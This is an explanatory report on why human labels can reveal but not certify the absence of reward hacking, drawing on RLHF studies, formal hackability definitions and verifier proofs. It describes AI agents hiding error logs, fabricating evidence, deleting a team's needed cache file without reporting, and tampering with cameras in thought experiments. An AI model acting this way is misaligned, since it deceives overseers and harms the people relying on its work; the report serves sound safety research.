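# Why Human Labels Can Reveal Reward Hacking but Cannot Certify Its Absence

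## How reward hacking is measured with human labels

Reward hacking is behaviour by which an AI system gets a high score, or a person's approval, without doing what its developers wanted. The term comes from reinforcement learning, a family of training methods in which a program attempts a task many times, receives a number (the reward) for each attempt, and gradually shifts towards behaviour that earned more reward. The reward is seldom a perfect measure of the goal. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites two early examples. A program trained to play a boat game went in circles, hitting the same target repeatedly. A summarising program learned to score well on ROUGE, an automatic measure of overlap with a reference summary, but people could barely read its summaries.

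Anyone watching the boat could see the problem, but other hacks look like success, so developers and outside testers have to search for them. Usually, a judge examines a sample of outputs, and the testers report the share that the judge marks as hacks. Gray Swan, an AI safety and security firm, reports rates of this kind in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched on 1 December 2026. The tests give ordinary tasks to agents, which are language models that act as well as write, for instance by running commands and deleting files. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a reward-hacking rate of 0.8% on the tracker, among the lowest of the 20 models there.

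That 0.8% is an average. Gray Swan calculated the share of runs in which the agent cheated in each scenario, then took the mean over 25 scenarios. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would get the same 0.8% as a model that cheated in 0.8% of its runs in every scenario. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that the scenarios cover 11 environments, with five repetitions of each variant, and that the confidence intervals are wide. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, for example, has a rate of 4.1% and an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. The differences between models can be much larger than that, as Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated at a rate of 62.8%. The usual confidence interval accounts only for chance variation in which runs were sampled, not for a judge misreading a run.

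Gray Swan (2026) does not state on the tracker's front page or in the launch press release who or what decided that a run counted as cheating. It may have been a program that checks for forbidden actions, a language model reading the record of the run, people, or some mixture. Faisal describes one of the test cases, which shows why this matters. An agent had to free up space in a build cache, a store of software components shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. A judge who looks only at the free disk space will find the task complete. To recognise the hack, the judge has to know that the other team still needed the file.

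*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) notes that detection typically relies on human inspection or on language models acting as judges, and that both can be unreliable. It instead builds detectable hacks into the tasks so that software can identify them automatically. This shows whether an agent used a planted hack, but the agent may find one that nobody planted. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) counted hacks in programming tasks by three automatic methods: unit tests that the agent never saw, a language model as judge, and a detector for edits to the test files. It compared these methods with human review and with one another, and found the language model highly effective in unambiguous cases. A judge's agreement with human reviewers is good evidence about hacks the reviewers can see, but when the reviewers find nothing, that agreement adds no evidence that there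 was no hack.

### From human judgement to a training signal

Developers use human judgements of model outputs both to train models and to evaluate finished ones. Here, a labeller is a person who makes these judgements, usually with limited time and information. Labellers' judgements enter training through a three-step procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In 2024, Wen and colleagues called RLHF the most popular method of post-training, the stage in which developers refine a language model after it has learned to predict text.

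In the first step, people judge outputs, often by reading two answers to the same request and picking the better one. Wen and colleagues took some of their judgements from ChatbotArena, a public website where users type in a request and indicate which of two different models' answers they prefer.

In the second step, developers train a reward model to imitate those judgements. This separate model takes a request and an answer and returns a single number. For comparisons, if answer A scores d points higher than answer B, the standard formula for the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^(−d)). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices that people made. Developers use a reward model because the next step requires far more judgements than people could supply at a bearable cost.

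In the third step, developers train the policy, which is the language model they want to improve, against the reward model. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm changes the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. No person needs to read the answers during this process. The policy will tend to produce more of whatever the reward model over-scores.

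*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a recent example. OpenAI trained an AI with a reward model that gave higher scores to outputs mentioning goblins and other mischievous creatures than to similar outputs without them. Models trained this way learned to mention such creatures. OpenAI then used some of their outputs to fine-tune new models, and this loop caused several models to mention creatures excessively.

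### The intended reward, human ratings and the training reward

Wen and colleagues distinguish three measures of output quality in RLHF. The intended reward, which they call the "oracle reward", is what developers want the model to optimise, such as the correctness of an answer. Establishing it typically takes expert evaluators with no time limit, often several per output, which is too expensive for large-scale training or evaluation. Developers instead collect human ratings, usually from individuals working under time pressure. These raters take shortcuts, miss subtle errors, and approve flawed answers that are assertive, flattering or long. The training reward is an automatic substitute for human ratings, usually a reward model's score. It inherits the weaknesses of those ratings and can add others.

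The programming task that Wen and colleagues set up illustrates the distinction. A program earns the intended reward if it passes all the unit tests for its problem, which are small automatic checks of whether the program gives the right result. People with no time limit designed these tests, an average of 34 per problem. The human rating is a student's verdict after at most ten minutes. To choose a training reward, the researchers ran a pilot study of how students judged programs and found that they often wrote a few simple tests of their own, 2.4 per program on average. So the training reward went to any program that passed the two simplest tests. This crude rule had a correlation of 0.59 with the students' verdicts, nearly as high as the correlation between one student and another (0.63). The intended reward had a correlation of 0.49 with the verdicts, so in this set-up students' approval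 was more closely related to passing two easy tests than to being correct.

Even the intended reward is somewhat idealised here, since a program could pass 34 tests and fail a thirty-fifth, but it was the best measure anyone had.

Keeping human ratings separate from the training reward matters because a policy can exploit that reward in ways people notice immediately, as with the unreadable summaries. Wen and colleagues consider such hacks less harmful because people who recognise a bad output can reject it. Human ratings stop working as a safeguard when bad outputs also convince people, and Wen and colleagues found in their experiment that ordinary RLHF can produce such outputs.

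### Counting the hacks

In this report, a reward hack is an output or action that earns approval or reward while failing the intended task. The true hacking rate is the share of outputs that are reward hacks, whether or not anyone notices. The labelled hacking rate is the share that labellers flag as reward hacks. Suppose labellers judge 1,000 outputs, 100 of which are hacks.

| | Reward hack | Honest output | Total |
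|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by labellers | 60 | 9 | 69 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 891 | 931 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The true hacking rate is 10% and the labelled hacking rate is 6.9%. The labellers' sensitivity, the share of real hacks that they flag, is 60% (60 of 100), so their miss rate is 40%. Their specificity, the share of honest outputs that they leave unflagged, is 99% (891 of 900), so their false-alarm rate is 1%. Confirmed hacks are flagged outputs that a further check has shown to be reward hacks. If a more thorough check of the 69 flagged outputs removes the 9 false alarms, 60 confirmed hacks remain. Removing false alarms matters because enough of them can push the labelled rate above the true rate.

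"Honest output" includes failed work as well as good work. A program that crashes on every test counts as honest because it gains no reward by failing. In contrast, *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, describes models that got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or subverting the set-up of the task. When asked, the models could also show that they knew users did not want this. Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology describe the problem as models converging in training on unintended solutions that bring a high reward. Both accounts focus on how the models got the reward.

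An ordinary mistake that a hurried labeller approves fits the literal definition of a reward hack, since the output won approval while failing the task. But the model may have just got the answer wrong, without exploiting anything, and the labeller didn't notice. It seems closer to common usage to call this an error and to keep "hack" for outputs that win approval by exploiting a weakness in the judging. Evaluators often can't tell from a single output which of the two it is, so they need a rule for such cases before they start counting. Two teams with different rules can report different rates for the same outputs.

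Wen and colleagues use "false positive" to mean a wrong output that an evaluator approved, because their positive verdict is "this output is correct". In the table above, the positive verdict is a flag, so the same event is a miss and falls in the row of unflagged outputs. A false alarm is the opposite mistake, in which labellers flag an honest output. In one of their question-answering set-ups, Wen and colleagues give a false positive rate of 41.0% before RLHF, which in the terms used here is a miss rate of 41.0% and a sensitivity of 59.0%. These rates cover every wrong answer, hack or not, and people may be better or worse at spotting hacks than at spotting mistakes.

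In a real evaluation, the evaluator does not have the columns of the table. Labelling produces only 69 flagged outputs and 931 unflagged ones. A further check of the flagged outputs would show that 60 are hacks and 9 are false alarms, but the 40 hacks among the unflagged outputs would remain unidentified. The evaluator therefore cannot calculate the labellers' sensitivity from the labels, because the calculation requires the total number of hacks, including the 40 that the labellers missed.

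Developers still have to act on such numbers. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that safety evaluations help the company decide whether a model is ready to deploy, and warns that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". The 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra is likewise the share of runs that some judge recognised as cheating, which leaves open how many hacks the judge missed.

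## Whether an output that every labeller approves can still be a reward hack

In the table of 1,000 outputs, 40 count as hacks although the labellers did not flag them. Someone could object that developers use human approval because they have no better statement of what they want from a model. If approval is the standard, an output that every labeller approves has met it. On this view, the 40 outputs are not hacks, so nobody needs to worry about labellers missing them.

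The objection is correct for some tasks. If a person asks for a joke that will make them laugh, and they laugh, the joke has succeeded. But most requests are for something other than the person's own reaction, such as a program that works or an answer that is true. People approve these outputs because they believe they got what they asked for, and that belief can be false.

### Actual approval, informed approval and facts

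Actual approval is the verdict a labeller gave with the evidence and time they had. Informed approval is the verdict the same labeller would give with full information and as much time as they needed. Both are separate from facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks, such as whether a program returns the right number.

The three differ in the build-cache case. A labeller who saw only the free disk space would approve, but would object on learning that the agent had deleted another team's file, and the file was gone whether or not anyone learned about it. Anyone who holds that an output every labeller approves cannot be a reward hack has to say that the agent had succeeded until somebody told the labeller about the file, and had failed from then on, although the agent did nothing in between. Most developers would say instead that the labeller made a mistake.

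Wen and colleagues also assumed that an evaluator's verdict can be wrong, since they paid evaluators $3 for a correct verdict on a question and $1.50 for an incorrect one. Their standard for these questions was close to informed approval, because three to five people with no time limit had decided which answer was right. Their standard for programs was closer to fact, because a program either produces the expected result on a test or does not.

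*AI Finds A Way* (2026) explains that the mismatch between what designers intend and what earns reward can come from a flawed scoring rule or from a gap in the environment that lets an agent bypass the task. In both cases, the mismatch exists before any labeller looks at the output. Deleting a file that colleagues needed is a clear case, even though designers' intentions can be vague and people dispute borderline hacks in benchmarks.

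### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, offer a formal definition that makes it easier to see what the objection assumes. It compares two reward functions, which are rules that assign numbers to what an agent does. J₁(π) is the total reward that policy π earns on average under one rule, and J₂(π) is its average total under the other. The two rules are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

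J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Developers measure a proxy reward, J₂, in place of the intended reward, J₁. The two rewards are hackable if, within a given set of policies, switching from some policy π′ to another policy π raises J₂ but lowers J₁, and unhackable if no such switch exists. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) still uses this definition.

In these terms, the objection is that J₁ and J₂ are the same rule. If they are, no policy can score higher on one and lower on the other, so hacking is impossible by definition. But this gives no reason to believe that approval and the intended reward are the same for any particular task.

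Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is truly worth 1 point. Suppose the proxy counts only the attic, as approval might if the owner never looked anywhere else. Cleaning only the attic then earns 1 proxy point and is truly worth 1, while cleaning the bedroom and kitchen earns no proxy points but is truly worth 2. The proxy is hackable because it gives the higher score to the worse job.

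Now suppose that the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. This proxy is unhackable with respect to the true reward, since no change in which rooms the robot cleans can raise the proxy score and lower the true one. But a robot that skips the kitchen gets the same full proxy score as one that cleans the whole house. The definition of unhackability allows such ties because it rules out only reversals. If the task was to clean all three rooms, an output can therefore win full approval and still fail, so a proof of unhackability would not certify that every approved output had succeeded.

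Small changes in true value can also make a proxy hackable. If the rooms are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points, and the proxy gives 1 point for each, the proxy is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 points instead of 2, the attic and bedroom together still earn more proxy points than the kitchen alone, but their true value of 2.5 points is now lower than the kitchen's.

When an agent can choose among actions with any probabilities, two reward functions that rank policies differently are always hackable, unless one of them gives every policy the same score. So almost any approval-based reward that departs from the intended one could favour a policy that does worse by the intended reward. For a finite list of policies, useful unhackable proxies exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this second theorem by adding a condition on how often the policies take each action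 in each situation. These theorems do not establish whether training will find a policy that exploits the proxy.

Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a less strict definition in 2024, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. It covers only proxies that correlate with the true reward, and counts one as hackable if the policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than a chosen reference policy. A proxy that ranks a few policies in the wrong order, with little loss of true reward, could be unhackable by this definition but hackable by that of Skalse and colleagues. Both definitions require a true reward distinct from the proxy.

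### Rewarding what looks good from where the evaluator stands

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses RLHF when evaluators see only part of an agent's work. In the paper's model, the evaluator sees some of what happened, such as a log file, and forms a belief about the rest. The evaluator then judges the run by its expected value given that belief. RLHF treats these judgements as if the evaluator had seen everything, so it trains the agent to produce runs that look valuable to the evaluator.

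For a run s, let G(s) be its true total reward and G_obs(s) the total that the evaluator would expect after seeing their part of it. The overestimation error is the amount by which the run looks better than it is:

E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s)).

Averaging over all the runs that a policy π produces gives its average overestimation error, Ē⁺(π), and its average apparent value, J_obs(π). The policy exhibits *deceptive inflation* relative to a reference policy π_ref if

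Ē⁺(π) > Ē⁺(π_ref) and J_obs(π) > J_obs(π_ref).

A policy meets this definition when the evaluator overrates that policy more than the reference policy is overrated, and the policy also looks better overall. Lang and colleagues use the truly best policy as the reference. The definition does not mention intent to deceive, so a policy can meet it without anything like a plan.

Suppose verdicts are yes-or-no, with a success worth 1 and a failure 0, and labellers count every unflagged output as a success. Each missed hack then adds an overestimation error of 1, so the 40 missed hacks among 1,000 outputs add 0.04, their share of all outputs, to the average error.

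One example in the paper is an agent that installs software. It first installs the drivers for a graphics card, and can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on the card. The agent can add an instruction that discards error messages. If the installation then fails, the log contains nothing about CUDA, just as if the agent had never tried. In the case below, the evaluator thinks these two explanations are equally likely, and the agent loses 1 point for hiding a failure because the evaluator would dislike it.

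| What happened after the drivers were installed | What the log shows about CUDA | True value | Value to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed successfully | Success | 11 | 11 |
| Installation failed, error logged | Error | −4 | −4 |
| Installation failed, error hidden | Nothing | −5 | −2 |
| Agent did not try | Nothing | 1 | −2 |

The −2 is the average of −5 and 1. Suppose the installation succeeds half the time. An agent that logs its errors has an average value of 3.5, halfway between 11 and −4, and the evaluator rates it correctly. An agent that hides them has a true average of 3.0, halfway between 11 and −5, but an apparent average of 4.5, halfway between 11 and −2. RLHF therefore selects the agent that hides its errors. The evaluator overrates that agent's failures by 3 points, or 1.5 points averaged over all runs, so the agent meets both conditions for deceptive inflation.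 This is also a reversal of the kind Skalse and colleagues define, since the policy with the higher apparent value has the lower true value.

The result depends on how suspicious the evaluator is. With the 1-point penalty, RLHF selects hiding if the evaluator thinks the probability that a silent log conceals a failure is below 5/6, or about 83%, and selects honest logging if it is above that. Lang and colleagues also ran the training with a simulated evaluator, and the agent chose to hide its errors in all ten runs of the case in the table.

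Making the evaluator more suspicious does not always help. Suppose the installation succeeds only 10% of the time and the evaluator is 90% sure that a silent log conceals a failure. The best policy is to stop after the drivers, which is worth 1 point, but the evaluator estimates its value at −4.4. RLHF therefore selects an agent that tries the installation openly, at an average value of −2.5. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*, where an agent gives up real value to avoid looking worse than it is. They prove that, when the same events always produce the same observations, any policy that is best by apparent value but not by true value shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The comparison is with a policy that is best by true value but not by apparent value.

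This mathematics assumes that evaluators cannot see everything but competently judge what they do see. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) applies the same framework to evaluators who lack the time and capacity to assess a full record, which is more usual for labellers. The model also assumes that evaluators do not know the agent's policy. A perfectly rational evaluator who knew the policy exactly would not be fooled on average, but would have little need to look at the outputs.

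Telling the learning algorithm what the evaluator can see helps only sometimes. When Lang and colleagues gave RLHF an exact model of the evaluator's beliefs, the agent in the table's example still hid its errors. A successful installation leaves the same log with or without the instruction that hides errors, so the feedback could not determine separate values for the two cases. For one special case, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) suggests training the reward model only on what the evaluators saw, so that it does not learn to associate their judgments with events they could not see. The paper claims only that this could in theory let the reward model generalise to complete records.

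All these agents act in tiny invented environments, which show that the incentive exists but not how often it matters. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a benchmark that plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, gives some idea of how much a partial view can conceal. Two language-model judges agreed that 681 runs contained reward hacking, but in 272 of them (40%) neither judge considered the exploit directly visible in the submitted code. In one task, the judges agreed on 41 hacks and relied on the record of the agent's steps to identify every one. A labeller who read only the finished code could easily have approved them. These figures describe where models found their evidence, so they do not measure how often people would miss a hack.

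### Four grades of undetectability

The evaluator in the CUDA example could have learned the truth in seconds by checking whether CUDA was installed. Other hacks are much harder to expose, and it helps to rank them by who would fail to notice them.

| Grade | Who misses the hack | What could reveal it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | This labeller, in the time allowed | More time, or a fuller view | A program that fails on inputs the labeller did not try |
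| 2 | Any expert working unaided | Tools, records or access | A made-up figure from a source that the judge cannot open |
| 3 | Experts with all the tools they have | New science or new instruments | Camera tampering that exploits unknown physics |
| 4 | Everyone, with any evidence | Nothing | Advice that would survive any amount of reflection |

The argument about human labels requires only grade 1. If one hack got past the labellers in the time they had, the count of confirmed hacks is lower than the true count, even if a colleague with more time would have caught it. You can accept this without believing in undetectable hacks. Even someone who thinks that approval defines success can accept it, as long as they mean informed approval, because the labeller would withdraw their approval after seeing the hack.

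In Wen and colleagues' experiment, students evaluated programs using tests they wrote themselves. These tests avoided complex inputs such as large integers, so a program that failed on large integers could still pass them all. Through RLHF, the model learned to produce partly incorrect programs that passed every test its evaluators wrote. The students could have exposed these faults if they had thought of the right input in time.

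A fabricated statistic can be harder to detect. Suppose an answer supports its conclusion with a figure of 62% from a paywalled report that contains no such figure. If 62% is plausible, a leading expert may accept it as readily as a novice does. Anyone with a copy of the report could check the figure in a minute, but the expert doesn't have one and can't make up for that with skill, so the hack is at grade 2. The grade depends on the circumstances of the judging as well as on the output. Wen and colleagues found that models trained to answer questions learned to fabricate supporting evidence, but their evaluators had the source passage, around 5,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and three minutes to use it. For those evaluators, the same hack was at grade 1.

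### The diamond in the vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe a case that can reach grade 3. An AI guards a diamond in a vault by operating equipment too complicated for the owner to follow. Its predictor uses the camera's footage so far and a proposed series of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the actions whose videos they like best. Actions that keep the diamond safe do well, but so do actions that replace it with a convincing fake or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond. A follow-up, the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, describes the problem as distinguishing a diamond that actually remains in the vault from one that only appears to.

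Christiano and colleagues then describe tampering that is progressively harder to detect. In one example, the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. A human operator exploits one of them, while an observer thinks of three others, checks those and finds nothing wrong. The observer missed the trick but would understand it as soon as the operator explained it, so the trick is at grade 1.

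An AI might instead corrupt the camera's memory through some property of transistors that no human knows about. Experts could then study the video and the list of actions for years without noticing anything. AI assistants might help them discover the missing physics, but Christiano and colleagues point out that training these assistants could take far more computation than training the AI in the vault. People might therefore still not know the physics when they had to judge the output. These scenarios are thought experiments, designed to find cases where a proposed training method would fail. They show that grade 3 hacks are conceivable, but they are not evidence that any existing system has produced one.

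Even convincing camera tampering doesn't change whether the diamond is in the vault, which is what the owner cares about. The hack also leaves evidence, because a system that correctly predicts what a tampered camera will show must reflect the tampering somewhere in its calculations. Christiano and colleagues wanted to train the system to report the tampering, but no known method was certain to work.

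They restrict their problem to questions whose answer would be unambiguous to someone who understood what was going on. This excludes puzzles about definitions but keeps many facts that nobody has noticed. For example, suppose someone replaces a chair piece by piece between 7:05 and 7:06 with identical-looking parts. People can argue about whether it is still the same chair, but it would be plainly false to say that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it.

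### Hacks that no evidence could reveal

The evidence for some facts may be lost for good. Suppose a fire destroys every copy of the report that supposedly contained the 62% figure, and no record survives of how the model came up with it. The figure was still either in the report or not. Anyone who denies this has to hold that a statement is neither true nor false if nobody can ever check it, which is a much stronger claim than that approval defines success. However, no auditor could ever count the hacks that are impossible to check, so nobody has grounds for saying how many there are.

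*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that, in training with automatic checkers, no monitor that uses only the training record can tell whether accepted answers include hacks. This limit doesn't apply to evidence from outside the record, so a person could still check the answers in some other way.

The objection is stronger for advice about what to value. Christiano and colleagues imagine a person who watches a ten-second advert by a brilliant marketer whose only aim is to increase the number of paperclips. Five years later, the person concludes that paperclips are great, devotes their time to making them, and finds nothing wrong with their own reasoning. Suppose that a language model's advice has the same effect, and that the person would go on endorsing it however much they learned and however long they reflected. If the developers intended only to produce advice that its recipient would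 endorse after unlimited reflection, this advice achieves their objective, and no output with that kind of informed approval can be a reward hack.

Christiano and colleagues would still like to avoid the paperclip outcome, and they suggest a way to recognise it. The person could have watched many other adverts, and had no strong preference beforehand about which one to watch. After almost any of them, the person would have thought the paperclip outcome pretty bad. A conclusion that depends on one carefully chosen advert is therefore suspect, even if nobody can find a flaw in the reasoning behind it.

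The paper acknowledges that making this idea precise brings many complications. Suppose most possible atmospheres would slowly drive people mad. Comparing people's conclusions across all possible atmospheres would then make madness look like the proper result of reflection, and sanity like the product of manipulation. To avoid this, the paper proposes giving extra weight to the conditions people are adapted to, which requires a judgement about which conditions those are.

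The proposal also changes the standard from what the person would endorse in the life they actually led to what they would endorse across many possible lives. Developers who adopt the wider standard can call the paperclip advice a hack, but the hack is then no longer at grade 4, because a good prediction of what the person would have concluded without the advice could expose it. Under the narrower standard, developers have no reason to call it a hack. To call it a hack and also maintain that no evidence could reveal it, someone must believe that some things are worth valuing regardless of what anyone would conclude about them.

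## Why human labels cannot show that reward hacking is absent

Most reward hacks leave evidence that somebody could find, but labellers have to judge with the evidence in front of them. Suppose a language model answers 1,000 questions, and 50 of its answers each rest on an invented figure attributed to a paywalled report, like the 62% in the earlier example. The labellers cannot check the figures, so they approve all 1,000 answers and flag none. They would have done the same if the 50 figures had been genuine, because they would have read the same answers.

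The general argument runs as follows:

1. A label depends only on what the labeller can tell apart.
2. Some reward hacks may look to the labeller exactly like honest work.
3. If so, a model that produces these hacks gets the same labels as a model that produces the honest work they resemble.
4. So no statistic calculated from the labels can show which of the two models the labellers were judging.

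Certifying absence means establishing that the true hacking rate is zero or below a stated limit, without relying on unproved assumptions about what judges miss. If the argument is sound, labels alone cannot do this, no matter how many developers collect.

### What the argument assumes

The argument starts from a lemma that *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) proves as part of a theory of capability tests. Let P(s) be what a judge perceives of an item s. The judge must base the verdict on P(s), so two items with P(s) = P(s′) get the same verdict. This is close to a truism, and it applies to a leading expert or a language model as much as to a hurried labeller, although the expert can tell more items apart. It also applies to anything else a labeller might report, such as a score out of ten, a written comment or a degree of confidence. More detailed labels therefore give developers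 more information only about what the labeller perceived.

People are less consistent than the lemma suggests, and may reject in the afternoon what they approved in the morning. Mahran handles randomness by treating its source as one more input. For labellers, this means an invented figure and an equally plausible genuine one have the same chance of approval, even if each verdict depends on the labeller's mood.

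Because the second step says "may", the argument doesn't require proof that invisible hacks exist, only that the labels leave the possibility open. In some tasks, other knowledge rules out that possibility. For example, a labeller can completely check the sum of two small numbers, so a wrong answer cannot pass for a right one. By contrast, Wen and colleagues' students could not rule out faults on the large integers they never tested. The argument is therefore stronger when there is more doubt about what the labellers could have missed.

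The conclusion covers every statistic of the labels, including the approval rate, its trend over time and the level of agreement between labellers. To infer from a high approval rate that some approved outputs failed, the evaluator must know how many tasks are solvable, and that knowledge has to come from somewhere other than the labels. For example, if only 60% of the tasks in a test are solvable and labellers approve 90% of the outputs, at least 30% of the outputs were approved despite failing.

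### A proof for automatic verifiers

Moya, Thornley and Lin prove three results of this kind in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. They study training in which a program, the verifier, accepts or rejects each answer that a model gives. R(x, y) is 1 if the verifier accepts answer y to request x, and 0 otherwise. c(x, y) is 1 if the answer is correct, and 0 if it is wrong. A hack is a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, even if it is an ordinary mistake. The proofs assume that the verifier never rejects a correct answer (c ≤ R).

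The same verdicts fit many different accounts of which answers are correct. Here are three such accounts for a case with only three possible answers.

| Answer | Verdict | Account 1 | Account 2 | Account 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Accepted | Correct | Correct | Hack |
| B | Accepted | Correct | Hack | Correct |
| C | Rejected | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

A monitor is an algorithm that uses the training record to look for hacks. The record contains every request, answer and verdict so far, along with the model's internal parameters and anything calculated from them. Moya and colleagues made the record this complete so that poor record-keeping could not explain their results.

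Proposition 4.1 is about detecting whether there are any hacks. If two training runs start from the same model and use the same random choices, but Account 1 is true in one and Account 2 in the other, both runs draw the same request and produce the same answer. Both get the same verdict, because R does not depend on which account is true, so training changes the model in the same way. The two records therefore match after the first step, and by the same reasoning after every later step. A monitor that reads only the record will raise an alarm in both runs or in neither. If the monitor makes random choices of its own, its chance of a correct alarm under Account 2 equals its chance of a false alarm under Account 1.

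Suppose the developers know that hacks exist and want to find them. Proposition 4.2 compares Accounts 2 and 3, which both contain a hack but disagree about every accepted answer. The proof constructs Account 3 from Account 2 by swapping the correct answers with the hacks. Since the records are again identical, the monitor makes the same prediction about answer A under both accounts, and that prediction is wrong under exactly one of them. Its probabilities of error under the two accounts therefore add up to 1, so under at least one account it does no better than a coin toss.

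Developers might not need to find each hack if they could make hacks rarer without making correct answers rarer. Proposition 4.3 shows that no method using only the record can guarantee this. To succeed, such a method must make answer B but not answer A less likely under Account 2, and A but not B less likely under Account 3. It makes the same change to the model in both cases, so it must fail in at least one.

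This also applies to a common precaution, a penalty for moving too far from a reference model. The penalty can limit how much more often the model hacks than the reference model does, but it does not depend on which answers are correct. Suppose two answers are accepted, one correct and one a hack, and the reference model gives the correct one half the time while the current model gives it 70% of the time. The penalty pulls the current model back towards 50%, which makes the hack more common.

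All three propositions show that no guarantee holds under every account compatible with the verdicts. Some of these accounts are absurd, such as one in which "2 + 2 = 4" is a wrong answer. A monitor that can do arithmetic can rule out that account, and Moya and colleagues accept that knowledge of a task can rule out the accounts their proofs use. A monitor may therefore work well on a particular task, but its success will come from something other than the verdicts. For this reason, Moya and colleagues turn to audits, which reveal whether selected answers are correct.

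### From a verifier to a human labeller

Unlike a verifier, which applies a fixed rule, a human labeller can investigate by running a program or looking up a source, and the truth then affects the label. The result therefore covers fewer cases, but it still holds. Labels can help distinguish between accounts of the facts that would have led the labeller to see different things. The proof still works for accounts under which the labeller would have seen exactly the same things. Given the same output and the same observations, the labeller gives the same label, or has the same chance of giving each label, and training on that label changes the model in the same way.

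Labellers also learn and get tired, which makes no difference if they would have learned the same things and tired at the same rate under either account. But if a colleague tells them about a file that the agent deleted, this gives them evidence that their earlier view did not contain. The human version of the result therefore applies to hacks that the labellers' own investigation would not expose and that nobody tells them about. Lang and colleagues' model of human feedback has the same structure, with some randomness in the evaluator's choices.

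A hack can be invisible to a labeller in two ways. In the paywalled-report example, the answer reads the same whether the figure is genuine or invented, and only the contents of the report differ. A faulty program does differ from a correct one, but the labeller won't notice if the difference is in code they don't read or test. The verifier proofs cover the first case directly because they keep the answer fixed and vary whether it is correct. The second case needs the more general argument, in which different outputs look the same to the judge.

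People often reject good work, so the assumption that no correct answer is rejected fails for them. Moya and colleagues made this assumption to rule out wrongful rejections as the cause of any fall in correct answers during training. Without it, more accounts fit the same verdicts, because some rejected answers may be correct. The accounts used in the proofs still fit too, so the verdicts still cannot guarantee that reward hacking is absent.

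Developers might instead try to infer the labellers' mistakes from the labels. A labeller who always approves confident answers may want correct answers but mistake confidence for correctness, or may simply want confident answers. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that different combinations of aims and ways of pursuing them can produce the same behaviour. Even a reasonable preference for simple explanations can fail to distinguish the true explanation from others that would lead to very bad results. Researchers therefore have to add assumptions about what people want.

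Assumptions about what people believe can help too. Lang and colleagues prove that if an evaluator's beliefs are known, their feedback determines the true value of each run up to a constant and a remaining ambiguity. This ambiguity may be large enough to permit a very bad policy, or it may vanish. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* shows that it vanishes if, roughly, the evaluator's beliefs across all possible observations cover every combination of features that can occur. The paper also concedes that researchers cannot realistically model human beliefs precisely. Even a perfect model of the evaluator would reveal only how much the evaluator minds invented figures, not whether a particular figure is invented.

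### The earlier result on corrupted rewards

Nine years before the verifier proofs, *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proved a similar result about agents that learn from unreliable rewards. The rewards may be unreliable because of, for example, a software bug, a faulty sensor or a human supervisor whom the agent has deceived. Each situation s has a true reward Ṙ(s) between 0 and 1, but the agent receives only an observed reward, R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s)), where the corruption function C_s may alter the true reward in any way.

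The proof turns the true rewards upside down. For any true reward and corruption function, define

Ṙ⁻(s) = 1 − Ṙ(s) and C⁻_s(x) = C_s(1 − x).

The second corruption function undoes the reversal, so the observed rewards are the same in both worlds. An observed reward of 0.9 might be an accurate report of a true 0.9 or a false report of a true 0.1. The agent acts the same way in both worlds because it observes the same rewards. Its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 at every step, so a higher true reward in one world means a lower one in the other. Everitt and colleagues conclude that if every true reward and every corruption function is possible, every agent's worst-case loss is at least half the largest worst-case loss that any agent could suffer.

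Everitt and colleagues give the example of a house robot that gets the maximum reward in the shower because water short-circuits its sensor. The robot could bake cakes instead in case the shower reward is false, but the cake reward might be the false one. They say this result is not surprising, because allowing every kind of corruption removes any connection between observed and true reward. They conclude that researchers should state exactly how they think the two are related.

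Weak assumptions of this kind may not be enough. Everitt and colleagues construct a set of simple worlds in which at most two situations have corrupt rewards. An agent that knows this limit and tries to account for the corruption can still settle permanently on a corrupt situation. With 100 situations that might be corrupt, its average loss can reach 0.99 per step, where the maximum reward is 1.

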